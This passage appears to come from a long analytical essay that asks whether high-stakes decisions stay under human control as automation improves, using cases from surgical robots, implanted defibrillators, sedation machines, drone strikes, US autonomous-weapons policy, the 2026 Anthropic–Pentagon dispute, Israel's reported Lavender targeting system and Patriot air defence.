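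German hospitals adopted ROBODOC, a hip-replacement robot, in the 1990s. Honl and colleagues compared it with manual surgery in a trial of 154 patients, published in 2003. The system failed in 13 of 74 attempts, and the surgeons finished by hand. Among the patients whose robotic operation was completed, 18% later dislocated the new hip, compared with 4% after manual surgery. The robot placed the implants accurately, but reaching the bone with it seems to have damaged the surrounding muscles. German hospitals abandoned it within a few years as patients sued. They returned the task to surgeons because the operation as a whole had worse results, so their decision is little evidence of what they would do with a better machine.

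Later joint-replacement robots offer more support for the persistence claim. With the most widely used, Stryker's Mako, the surgeon holds the saw and the robot stops the blade from leaving the planned area. The company that makes TSolution One has also moved toward tools that the surgeon guides. Its newer TMINI, which the FDA cleared in 2023, is a handheld tool that corrects for the movement of the surgeon's hand, and Lee and colleagues place it one level lower. Many surgeons bought a robot they had to guide even though one that could mill the bone alone was on sale. They may have wanted to stay in control, but guided tools may also be quicker to set up, and Stryker sells its robot alongside its own popular implants, so the sales figures can't establish why surgeons chose them.

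A program controls the cutting in laser surgery, but the surgeon still decides whether to operate and what to correct. Unless carrying out a dangerous action counts as part of the decision, programmed cutting does not refute the claim that high-stakes decisions stay under human control. Implanted defibrillators are a harder case for that claim because no person decides when to give each shock.

### The implanted defibrillator

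An implanted defibrillator is a small battery-powered device, usually placed under the skin near the collarbone, with a wire running into the heart. It monitors the heart for ventricular fibrillation, in which the main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating, and for fast rhythms that can turn into it. A person in fibrillation passes out within seconds, and each minute without a shock lowers the chance of survival by roughly 7 to 10%. Surgeons in Baltimore first implanted one in a patient in 1980, and the FDA approved it for general use in 1985.

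The device measures the time between heartbeats. The patient's doctor programmes a rate limit, for example 200 beats a minute, and sets how long a fast rhythm must last before the device responds. When the heart rate stays above the limit for that long, the device checks whether the rhythm starts in the lower chambers. It looks at how suddenly the rhythm began, because exercise speeds up the heart gradually, whereas dangerous rhythms usually start abruptly. It also looks at whether the beats are regular, because atrial fibrillation, a common and less deadly disorder of the upper chambers, makes them irregular. Many devices also compare the shape of the electrical signal with a stored example of the patient's normal beat.

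If the rhythm still looks dangerous, the device may deliver a short burst of painless pacing pulses. If those fail, or the rhythm is very fast, it charges for several seconds, checks that the rhythm hasn't corrected itself, and delivers a shock of up to about 40 joules. Nobody approves the shock, and the patient is often alone. Gumbs and colleagues say these devices work at level 5 "in all but name".

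Large trials show that implanted defibrillators save lives in many high-risk patients. MADIT-II, published in 2002, enrolled 1,232 people whose hearts pumped weakly after a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of those without. In SCD-HeFT, a 2005 trial of 2,521 people with heart failure, 22% of those with a defibrillator died over nearly four years, compared with 29% of those given a placebo. The benefit depends on choosing the right patients. DANISH, a 2016 trial in people whose heart failure did not come from blocked arteries, found no significant reduction in deaths overall.

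The devices also give many needless shocks. In MADIT-II, 11.5% of patients with a defibrillator received at least one, and about 31% of all shock episodes were needless. Patients compare a shock to a kick in the chest, and some become anxious about the next one. A human check, which the review threshold from the first section might seem to require at this error rate, would spare some patients a painful shock but let others die. Waiting two minutes for a cardiologist to look at the signal would lower a patient's chance of surviving fibrillation by something like 14 to 20%. Air-defence crews face a similar lack of time when a missile is approaching.

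Doctors have reduced needless treatment by implanted defibrillators by changing when the devices respond. The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming them. Conventional programming began treatment at 170 heartbeats a minute. Another setting treated only rates of 200 or more, and a third waited longer before responding. Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of patients with conventional programming received needless treatment, counting pacing pulses as well as shocks, compared with 4% of those with the 200-beat limit. Deaths were also lower with that limit, at 3.2% compared with 6.6%. People can therefore improve a machine's life-and-death decisions considerably without taking part in them, provided they can learn from many past cases.

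Bystanders who use public defibrillators have only nominal control over the medical decision to give a shock. Most of these devices analyse the heart rhythm, and the bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock. The button lets the bystander first make sure that nobody is touching the patient, which is a real safety check. But bystanders can't judge the rhythm themselves, and the device won't deliver a shock if it classifies the rhythm as not needing one.

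The implanted defibrillator is strong evidence against the claim that low-stakes tasks are automated before high-stakes ones. It was automatically shocking human hearts in 1980, while research teams were still testing surgical robots that aim a camera by themselves in 2026.

Implanted defibrillators are a less simple test of whether high-stakes tasks stay under human control, because for most patients the device didn't replace anyone. A person whose heart stopped at home usually died before help came. Hospitals are a better test, since trained staff there already decided whether to give a shock. In the 1960s, coronary care units let nurses give shocks because patients died waiting for a doctor. Today, when a patient with an implanted defibrillator is in hospital, staff normally leave it switched on, letting the device make a high-stakes decision that they could make themselves.

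During operations with electric cutting tools, staff often suspend an implanted defibrillator's shocks and stand ready with an external one. The implanted device can mistake electrical interference from the tools for a deadly heart rhythm. The stakes are the same throughout, but staff take control back when the device becomes unreliable and return control to it afterwards.

### Soft tissue

Robots have far less independence when they operate on soft organs. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* (Vasey, Lippert et al., 2023) reviewed 129 studies published from 2010 to May 2022 and found none that had tested such a system on a patient. Researchers worked in simulation or on inorganic material in 116 of the studies, and on live pigs in only four.

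One system from that period, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), had already stitched together the bowels of four live pigs with more consistent spacing and stitch size than expert surgeons achieved, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. It still hasn't entered ordinary clinical use. That doesn't necessarily mean people are refusing a capable machine, because STAR relied on near-infrared markers to track the tissue and on a surgeon to select among its suture plans. Stitching neatly in four pigs also falls far short of handling whatever a surgeon may find in a sick patient.

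Khanna and colleagues doubt that AI can close that gap. They argue that surgeons rely on tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice and can't put into words, and that it may be impossible to replicate. This is a good argument against writing the rules of surgery by hand, but a weaker one against imitation learning, in which a neural network learns from recordings of people doing the task, so nobody has to state the rules.

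In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used imitation learning to teach a da Vinci robot part of a gallbladder removal. The team at Johns Hopkins University collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. Some began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, so that the robot could learn to recover. One network processes the video and outputs an instruction in plain English, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". Another network turns the instruction into movement.

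The researchers then tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not encountered before. It had to find the right duct and artery, clip them and cut them, which took 17 tasks according to The Robot Report. It succeeded on all eight without human help. The *SRT-H* project page shows one mistake, in which the robot began to put a clip across both tubes, then corrected itself and clipped only one. It also coped with red dye that imitated blood.

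The robot didn't remove the whole gallbladder, and the organs came from a butcher, so there was no bleeding, breathing or movement. Eight successes also don't rule out a high failure rate, since a robot that failed three times in ten would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Axel Krieger, the study's senior author, told Medical Design Briefs that the robot should next be tested on live animals and that reliability across thousands of cases was the largest remaining engineering problem.

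Clipping and cutting are among the most dangerous parts of the operation, since cutting the wrong duct can injure a patient for life. The team began with these steps rather than a safer one, such as holding the organ still, but it used dead organs, so no patient was at risk. Medical research generally moves from dead tissue to animals to patients, with the stakes rising at each stage. The claim that low-stakes work is automated first therefore describes the order of testing better than the choice of tasks.

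Other teams soon tested autonomous robots in live animals. In August 2025 the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced that its robot had held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel by itself in a live animal. The university presents the system as a possible third hand for the surgeon (CUHK, 2025). *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026) describes a robot that steered a thin tube into the ducts of two live pigs. The robot took an average of 223 seconds on its own and 253 seconds under an operator's control.

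Yee and colleagues in Seoul went further in September 2026, training two robot arms to remove the appendix from live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of the operation in four rabbits. The robot then attempted it on four others. The surgeon placed the instruments and handed over control. The robot then grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it off with an electrically heated tool. It completed three of the four operations. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm before the learned system had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

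The surgeon in Seoul still had one decision to make, identifying the phase of the operation and pressing a key to tell the robot. The team had built software to do this, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so they had to leave the decision to the surgeon. The surgeon could also take over at any moment, but the robot worked for only 15 to 34 seconds in each rabbit and used the heated tool for three to five seconds, which left little time to notice a wrong cut and stop it.

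Their preparatory tests also show how hard it is to tell when a surgical robot is good enough. The team compared 31 versions of the system in a simulator. In one series, the version that best predicted the surgeon's recorded movements was also the most dangerous. As the average prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, the share of runs in which the system pushed an instrument dangerously far out of line rose from 6% to 69%.

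Surgeons have also begun to use supervised autonomy in eye surgery. In October 2025, Horizon Surgical Systems announced that ten patients had undergone cataract surgery with its robot, Polaris, without adverse events, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World's First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025). The surgeon, Uday Devgan, fully controlled the robot in five of the operations. In the other five, he controlled it for part of the time and only supervised for the rest, as Krader reports in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*. The risk depends heavily on which steps the robot did alone, because holding the eye steady is much safer than breaking up the lens, but Krader doesn't specify them.

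Devgan is "100% certain" that a robot will outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons during his career. He also expects a surgeon to supervise every operation, perhaps from thousands of miles away. If he is right on both counts, cataract surgery would be a good test of the claim that high-stakes tasks stay under human control. Supervision could last a long time but become nominal, especially if the surgeon's skill fades for lack of practice.

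The surgical robots that look most like people have much less autonomy. In July 2026 a team at the University of California San Diego reported that it had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs using a humanoid robot. A senior surgeon steered the robot throughout from a console, according to *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026). The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second. The team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second, and the second pig had minor bleeding and a small bile leak. People clipped the duct and artery by hand because no suitable clipping tool fitted the robot. The Johns Hopkins robot did this step alone on dead organs.

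UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes one of the operations as the work of two humanoids side by side, but a second robot held the camera and tissue only briefly, during the first case, and a human assistant did most of that work. Surgeons were also much slower with the humanoid than with the da Vinci. In a standard exercise, 13 surgeons moved small objects between pegs in an average of 118 seconds with a da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held instruments.

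The case for humanoid robots is that they cost less than a da Vinci, fit into an ordinary operating room and could do other jobs. *Humanoid robots in the operating room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them for low-risk tasks first and riskier ones later. That order is sensible, but bone-milling robots and defibrillators didn't follow it.

### Regulation, liability and the profession

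American rules have required rather little of surgical robots so far, so regulation may not be the main reason surgeons still steer most of them. Companies brought 44 of the 49 robots in Lee's review to market through the 510(k) route, in which they show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The other five took the De Novo route, for moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data, though these included all three robots at level 3. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which small changes, each similar enough to the last to count as equivalent, add up to a very different machine.

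More autonomous robots may have to take the third route, premarket approval, which is much slower and more expensive. This would probably delay them, and small companies might not be able to afford it. But implanted defibrillators and eye lasers both went through premarket approval and kept their autonomy. Strict regulation makes a company prove that its machine works, but it doesn't necessarily require a person to make the decisions.

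The rules could still come to protect human control. Lee and colleagues note that with current robots at levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews and chooses the automated actions, which limits the risk. Some lawyers and doctors worry that a robot at level 4 or 5 would be practising medicine, which is outside the FDA's role in the United States. Gumbs and colleagues point out that European rules assume a device stays the same after certification, so a robot that learned and improved with every operation would not fit them.

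Liability gives manufacturers a reason to keep a surgeon formally in charge. When a surgeon steers the robot, the surgeon is responsible for a bad cut. Khanna and colleagues ask whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon is responsible when the robot chooses the cut. A company that expects to bear more of the loss will want a person to check the machine. It may also want a person there mainly to take the blame, even if that person lacks the time or information to prevent the error.

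A dispute over the surgical robot ROBODOC reached Germany's highest civil court in 2006. The court held that doctors may use a new method but must warn patients that it could have unknown risks. The patient lost because her doctors had told her about the risk of the nerve damage she later suffered. The ruling left surgeons free to let a machine cut, provided that patients gave informed consent.

Surgeons have an interest in staying in charge, and many sincerely think it is safer. Gumbs and two colleagues, all surgeons, want the surgeon to keep final clinical authority at every stage of their plan for smarter operating rooms. Some manufacturers make a similar promise. The Chinese heart-valve robot in Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) pauses every 3 to 5 millimetres until the surgeon confirms that it should continue. The surgeon is already steering it, so the pauses are a precaution against fatigue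 and slips. But the same article says that the robot can't make independent decisions or respond to emergencies, so its makers haven't yet had to choose between keeping a surgeon in control and letting a capable machine act alone.

Cost is a reason to reduce human control only if the machine saves somebody's time. A robot that operates while a surgeon watches still requires one surgeon per patient, and the robot itself adds to the cost. Savings begin when one surgeon can supervise several operations at once, or when someone who is paid less can supervise. Krieger and the San Diego team both cite a shortage of surgeons as a reason for more autonomy. Devgan, by contrast, thinks the benefit of robotic cataract surgery will be better results for everyone rather than fewer surgeons.

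Sedasys, a sedation machine from Johnson & Johnson, was a more direct test of cost pressure. It gave the drug propofol to healthy adults during colonoscopies and similar examinations. The machine monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing and heartbeat, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset to check that they could still respond. If something seemed wrong, it reduced or stopped the drug by itself, but only a clinician could increase the dose. This restriction made sense because too much sedation can stop a person breathing, while too little is unpleasant.

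In a trial of 1,000 patients, those sedated by the Sedasys machine had smaller drops in blood oxygen than those given the usual sedatives by the examining doctor's team. The FDA refused to approve the machine in 2010 but approved it in 2013. Press reports put its cost at $150 to $200 per procedure, while an anaesthetist could add up to $2,000 to the bill. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016 because too few hospitals were buying it.

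One explanation is that anaesthetists defended their work. Their American professional society had opposed the machine, and the FDA allowed its use only where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available, which reduced the saving. But Sedasys offered only light to moderate sedation, and many doctors and patients preferred the deeper sedation that an anaesthetist could give. The trial hadn't compared the machine with anaesthetists. Clinics also had to pay for the machine, while much of the saving went to the insurers or patients who often paid the anaesthetist.

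Sedasys therefore shows that a much cheaper machine won't necessarily take over, at least when the buyer doesn't keep the saving. It is weaker evidence that a profession can keep control of a high-stakes decision when a machine is cheaper and equally good, because Sedasys couldn't do everything an anaesthetist could. AI systems that renew prescriptions put similar pressure on doctors and cost far less to install.

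## Remotely piloted aircraft

Remote control keeps a drone's crew as safe as the operator of a bomb-disposal robot, but the crew often fires at places with people in them, and a mistake can kill a whole family. If people keep control of any high-stakes decisions, we would expect this to be one of them. In American drone strikes, a person still makes the final decision to fire, but software has taken over more and more of the work that comes before it.

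### From watching to shooting

General Atomics built the Predator drone for surveillance. From 1995 it flew unarmed over Bosnia and sent back live video. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the US Air Force fitted some Predators with a laser that could mark a target for another aircraft's bomb. In 2000 the CIA flew Predators over Afghanistan and filmed a man whom analysts took to be Osama bin Laden, but the aircraft were unarmed and could not strike him. In February 2001 the Air Force test-fired a Hellfire, an anti-tank missile that follows a laser spot, from a Predator in flight.

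Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials argued over whether the CIA or the military should fire the Predator's missiles. On 7 October, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a crew in Virginia watched a compound where they believed the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, was hiding. Commanders disagreed about the risk to other people there. The crew eventually fired at a vehicle outside, and Omar escaped.

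The larger Reaper joined the Predator in 2007 and could carry about 1,700 kilograms of weapons, far more than the Predator's two Hellfires. On both aircraft a pilot flies and fires while a sensor operator aims the camera and the laser, usually from a base in the United States. The Predator was used for low-stakes work before high-stakes work, as the order claim would predict, but people did both by remote control, so the order in which software took over parts of a strike is a better test of the claim.

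### The steps of a strike

| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Flags vehicles, people and buildings in video | Choose where to look and which flags to follow up |
| Identifying | Labels the type of object | Judge who somebody is and whether the law allows an attack |
| Tracking | Keeps the camera on a moving object | Pick the object and correct the tracker when it slips |
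| Deciding | Estimates the damage a weapon would do, and in some armies recommends targets | A commander approves the strike, often with a lawyer's advice |
| Releasing | Steers the missile to the laser spot | The pilot fires and the sensor operator holds the laser on the target |
| Assessing | Helps to sort the images | Watch the aftermath and judge who was hit |

Software took over target tracking early. If the tracker slips from a truck to its shadow, the operator sees the mistake on the screen and corrects it. Missile steering is harder to reconcile with the claim that lower-stakes tasks are automated first, because a stray missile can kill people nearby, yet the Hellfire has steered itself since the first armed flight. No pilot could steer it better by hand. The crew can still move the laser to divert the missile into empty ground if they notice a mistake in the seconds before it lands.

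Identification is the hardest step for both people and software. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bomb attack. A Reaper then fired a Hellfire missile at the car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that the team had interpreted innocent behaviour as confirmation of what it already believed. The video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but nobody on the team noticed. The inspector general recommended adding people whose job is to challenge the identification.

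The team had hours to exercise real control over that strike, and any of the several people watching could have objected. They failed because they all started from the same mistaken belief, and a second reviewer who shares the first one's belief catches few errors.

### Landing by hand

People kept control of one lower-stakes task, landing, for years although a machine did it well. The US Army's small Shadow drone lands itself, and so does its Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator from the same manufacturer. Army operators are enlisted soldiers who don't have to be qualified pilots, and they direct the aircraft largely through menus and a map. The Air Force gave its Predators to qualified pilots, who landed them with a stick and pedals. The pilots watched a narrow picture from a camera in the nose and couldn't feel the aircraft move. The satellite link to the United States added a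 delay of a second or more, so the Air Force stationed another crew near the runway to take off and land.

Kevin Williams of the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed military drone accidents in 2004. He found human factors in about two-thirds of the Predator's accidents and about a fifth of the Shadow's. In 2009 John Young, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said the Air Force had lost about a third of its Predators. Operator error, often during landing, was a common cause, and Young wanted the Air Force to adopt automatic landing.

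These figures make hand landing look worse than it was. Williams's samples were small, and his human factors include mistakes made far from the runway. A drone can also have a low share of human error because it often crashes for other reasons, and the Shadow had many mechanical failures. Air Force crews also improved while they were still landing by hand. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that the Predator's rate of serious accidents fell from 13.7 per 100,000 flight hours in its first dozen years to 4.79 from 2009 onwards.

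The Air Force gave up hand landing roughly a decade after the Army showed that a machine could do the task. It began to land Reapers automatically in 2018, and by 2021 it had shown that a distant crew could take off and land over the satellite link, without a second crew of pilots at the runway.

The delay probably had several causes, including the cost of refitting old aircraft and the attitudes of the officers who ran the programme, who were pilots and tend to regard landing as a central part of their job. These causes have little to do with the stakes. A bad landing could wreck an aircraft worth several million dollars and endanger people near the runway, but nobody was on board. People kept the task by choice and later automated it.

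### Too few crews and too much video

The Air Force has often had too few people to fly its drones. Keeping one patrol in the air around the clock takes about ten pilots, and the Air Force has run as many as 65 patrols. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the Air Force recruited 110 new drone pilots in 2013 against a goal of 179. By 2015 the Air Force was training about 180 a year and losing about 240. It cut the patrols to 60 that year and later offered pilots larger bonuses to stay.

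A shortage of crews is a stronger reason to automate landing than firing. A crew may watch a house for weeks before a strike that takes a few minutes, so automating the strike would save almost no working time, while automatic landing can remove the need for whole crews. The safer task can therefore be automated first, as expected, because doing so saves more labor, even if nobody considers the stakes.

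Watching video takes more hours than any other part of drone operations. In 2009, American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded about 24 years' worth of it. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to train software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. Google worked on the project but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after its employees protested.

Maven grew from a video tool into a system for choosing targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 on its use by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose analysts correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time. The software was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. A targeting officer said he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Signing off at this stage isn't an order to fire,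 and the accuracy figures are old for this field. But the corps was checking targets faster with software that made more mistakes than its own analysts did, the opposite of what one would expect from the persistence claim.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on weapons that choose their own targets dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), took effect in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A Reaper whose crew picks the target is therefore not an autonomous weapon under the directive.

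The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. A Pentagon official confirmed to Breaking Defense (2023) that the new version doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

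The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test a weapon under realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden attack, such as automatic air defence. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous drone that loses contact with its operator must not select new targets by itself.

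"Appropriate" has no agreed meaning. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgment depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a weapon that targets radar transmitters at sea needs less human judgment than one that targets people in a town. But the flexibility also makes violations hard to prove, and outsiders have very little information. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has carried out many drone strikes.

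Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can reportedly fly an entire attack by themselves. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must still decide whether to attack each target. This supports the persistence claim better than the Predator's record does, because the drone can act alone and people have chosen to require approval. It is still far from conclusive, because a drone that can carry out an attack alone may be bad at choosing targets. Just Security adds that such restrictions often reflect technical weaknesses, such as the risk of hacking or of unexpected situations in the field.

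The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. By late September, a few weeks after the deadline, the government had not published a new version, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese news-agency report that relays findings by the Washington Post.

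The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for AI that commanders can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Supervision would meet that definition even if nobody approved individual attacks, so a revised directive could comply with the memorandum and still drop prior approval wherever the military now practises it.

Some members of Congress want firmer rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the military would have to keep records of how the system selected its targets. Those records would help investigators after a bad strike,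 although they wouldn't necessarily show how carefully a person checked the target. The same draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to take full advantage of them.

The draft flatly prohibits AI from making one decision, whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This rule comes closest to the claim that high-stakes tasks stay under human control as automation improves, since it would apply however good the machine became. But few people want to automate this decision, so the military would give up little by keeping the rule.

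### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over who may limit military AI went to court. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute from that order through the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

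Trump responded on 27 February by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

The two sides disagreed less about the weapons themselves than their dispute suggests. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. His objection supports waiting, and would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to letting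 a supplier set any limit.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the main designation 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and accepted the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk. The judges were applying a procurement law and didn't rule on whether a machine may decide which people to kill.

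On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

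For now the September ruling stands, and it makes it harder for AI companies to keep limits on how the military uses their models. A company that refuses to let its model run autonomous weapons may lose its military business to a competitor that accepts "any lawful use". The June memorandum goes further, directing agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which the military depends. Any lasting limit would then have to come from the government.

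### Twenty seconds per target

Directive 3000.09 regulates weapons, but software can influence a strike before anyone selects a weapon. The most detailed allegations about such software come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to the officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They said other software alerted officers when a marked man had gone home, and the air force could then bomb the house, often with crewed jets.

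The officers said the army had checked a few hundred of Lavender's choices by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then let its staff rely on the system. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. He used the time mainly to check that the target was a man, because the militant groups had no women fighters, and he felt he had added nothing except a stamp of approval.

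If that account is accurate, the check caught only the cases where the software had marked a woman by mistake. An officer listening to a recording can recognize a woman's voice within seconds, but can't tell that quickly whether a man is a fighter or a relative who has inherited a fighter's phone. The share of errors caught, r in the formula for the review threshold, was therefore close to zero for men wrongly marked as fighters. If a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, that is about 3,700 people, though the officers didn't claim that the army attacked everyone on the list.

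The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must independently examine each target and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

The officers described software that marked people as suspected militants, and the military denied having any. Their accounts of the checks could both be true, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did under pressure to produce more targets. The officers were few and anonymous, and outsiders can't verify what they said. But several gave matching accounts, and people seldom exaggerate their own part in killing. The military could support its account by publishing how long analysts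 spent on each target and how many targets they rejected.

If the officers' account is true, they left most of a life-and-death judgment to software they knew was wrong about one time in ten, while a person still formally approved each strike. That would be a serious problem for the persistence claim. The formula suggests two reasons: properly checking dozens of targets a day would have taken far more analysts than the army had, and the people deciding how much to check were not the ones who would die from a mistake.

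American rules may not cover this kind of software. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons and by systems that recommend targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software-run chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under the current definitions, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target, however briefly the operator considered it.

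## Patriot air defence

The crew of an air-defence battery may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire, while a drone crew can watch a house for weeks. An incoming missile can kill the people the battery is protecting if the crew holds fire, but firing at the wrong object can kill a friendly pilot.

The US Army's Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has been able to fire by itself since the Army fielded it in 1984. Crews first used that ability in combat in 1991, about 27 years before the US Air Force let its Reaper drones land themselves. This is the reverse of the order claim, probably because delay can be deadly, as with implanted defibrillators. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes an example from the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers.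 The battery's computer had run for so long without a restart that a timing error had spoiled its tracking.

### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer keeps a record, or track, of each object the radar detects. It classifies each track by comparing the object's flight with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles and other threats. These threats include anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so could destroy the battery itself.

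The system also runs a check called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The computer treats a missing reply as a sign that the object is hostile, although the aircraft's equipment may have broken down.

In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch before Patriot fires. In automatic mode, the operator supervises, and Patriot fires unless the operator stops it. If the operator is distracted, Patriot can therefore launch in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

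John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies, including some of Hawley's, found the software too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

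Crews abandoned that restriction in the Gulf War and switched to automatic mode, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for the semi-automatic mode. The Army was very confident in the system after the war, although analysts disputed how many Scuds it had hit. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode, but the Army kept using it while reducing its crews' training and experience. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a gradual loss of control, as successive upgrades turned operators into supervisors without anybody redesigning their job.

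Patriot crews gave up much of their control before the system was good enough to take over, because it had appeared to succeed in one war.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings.

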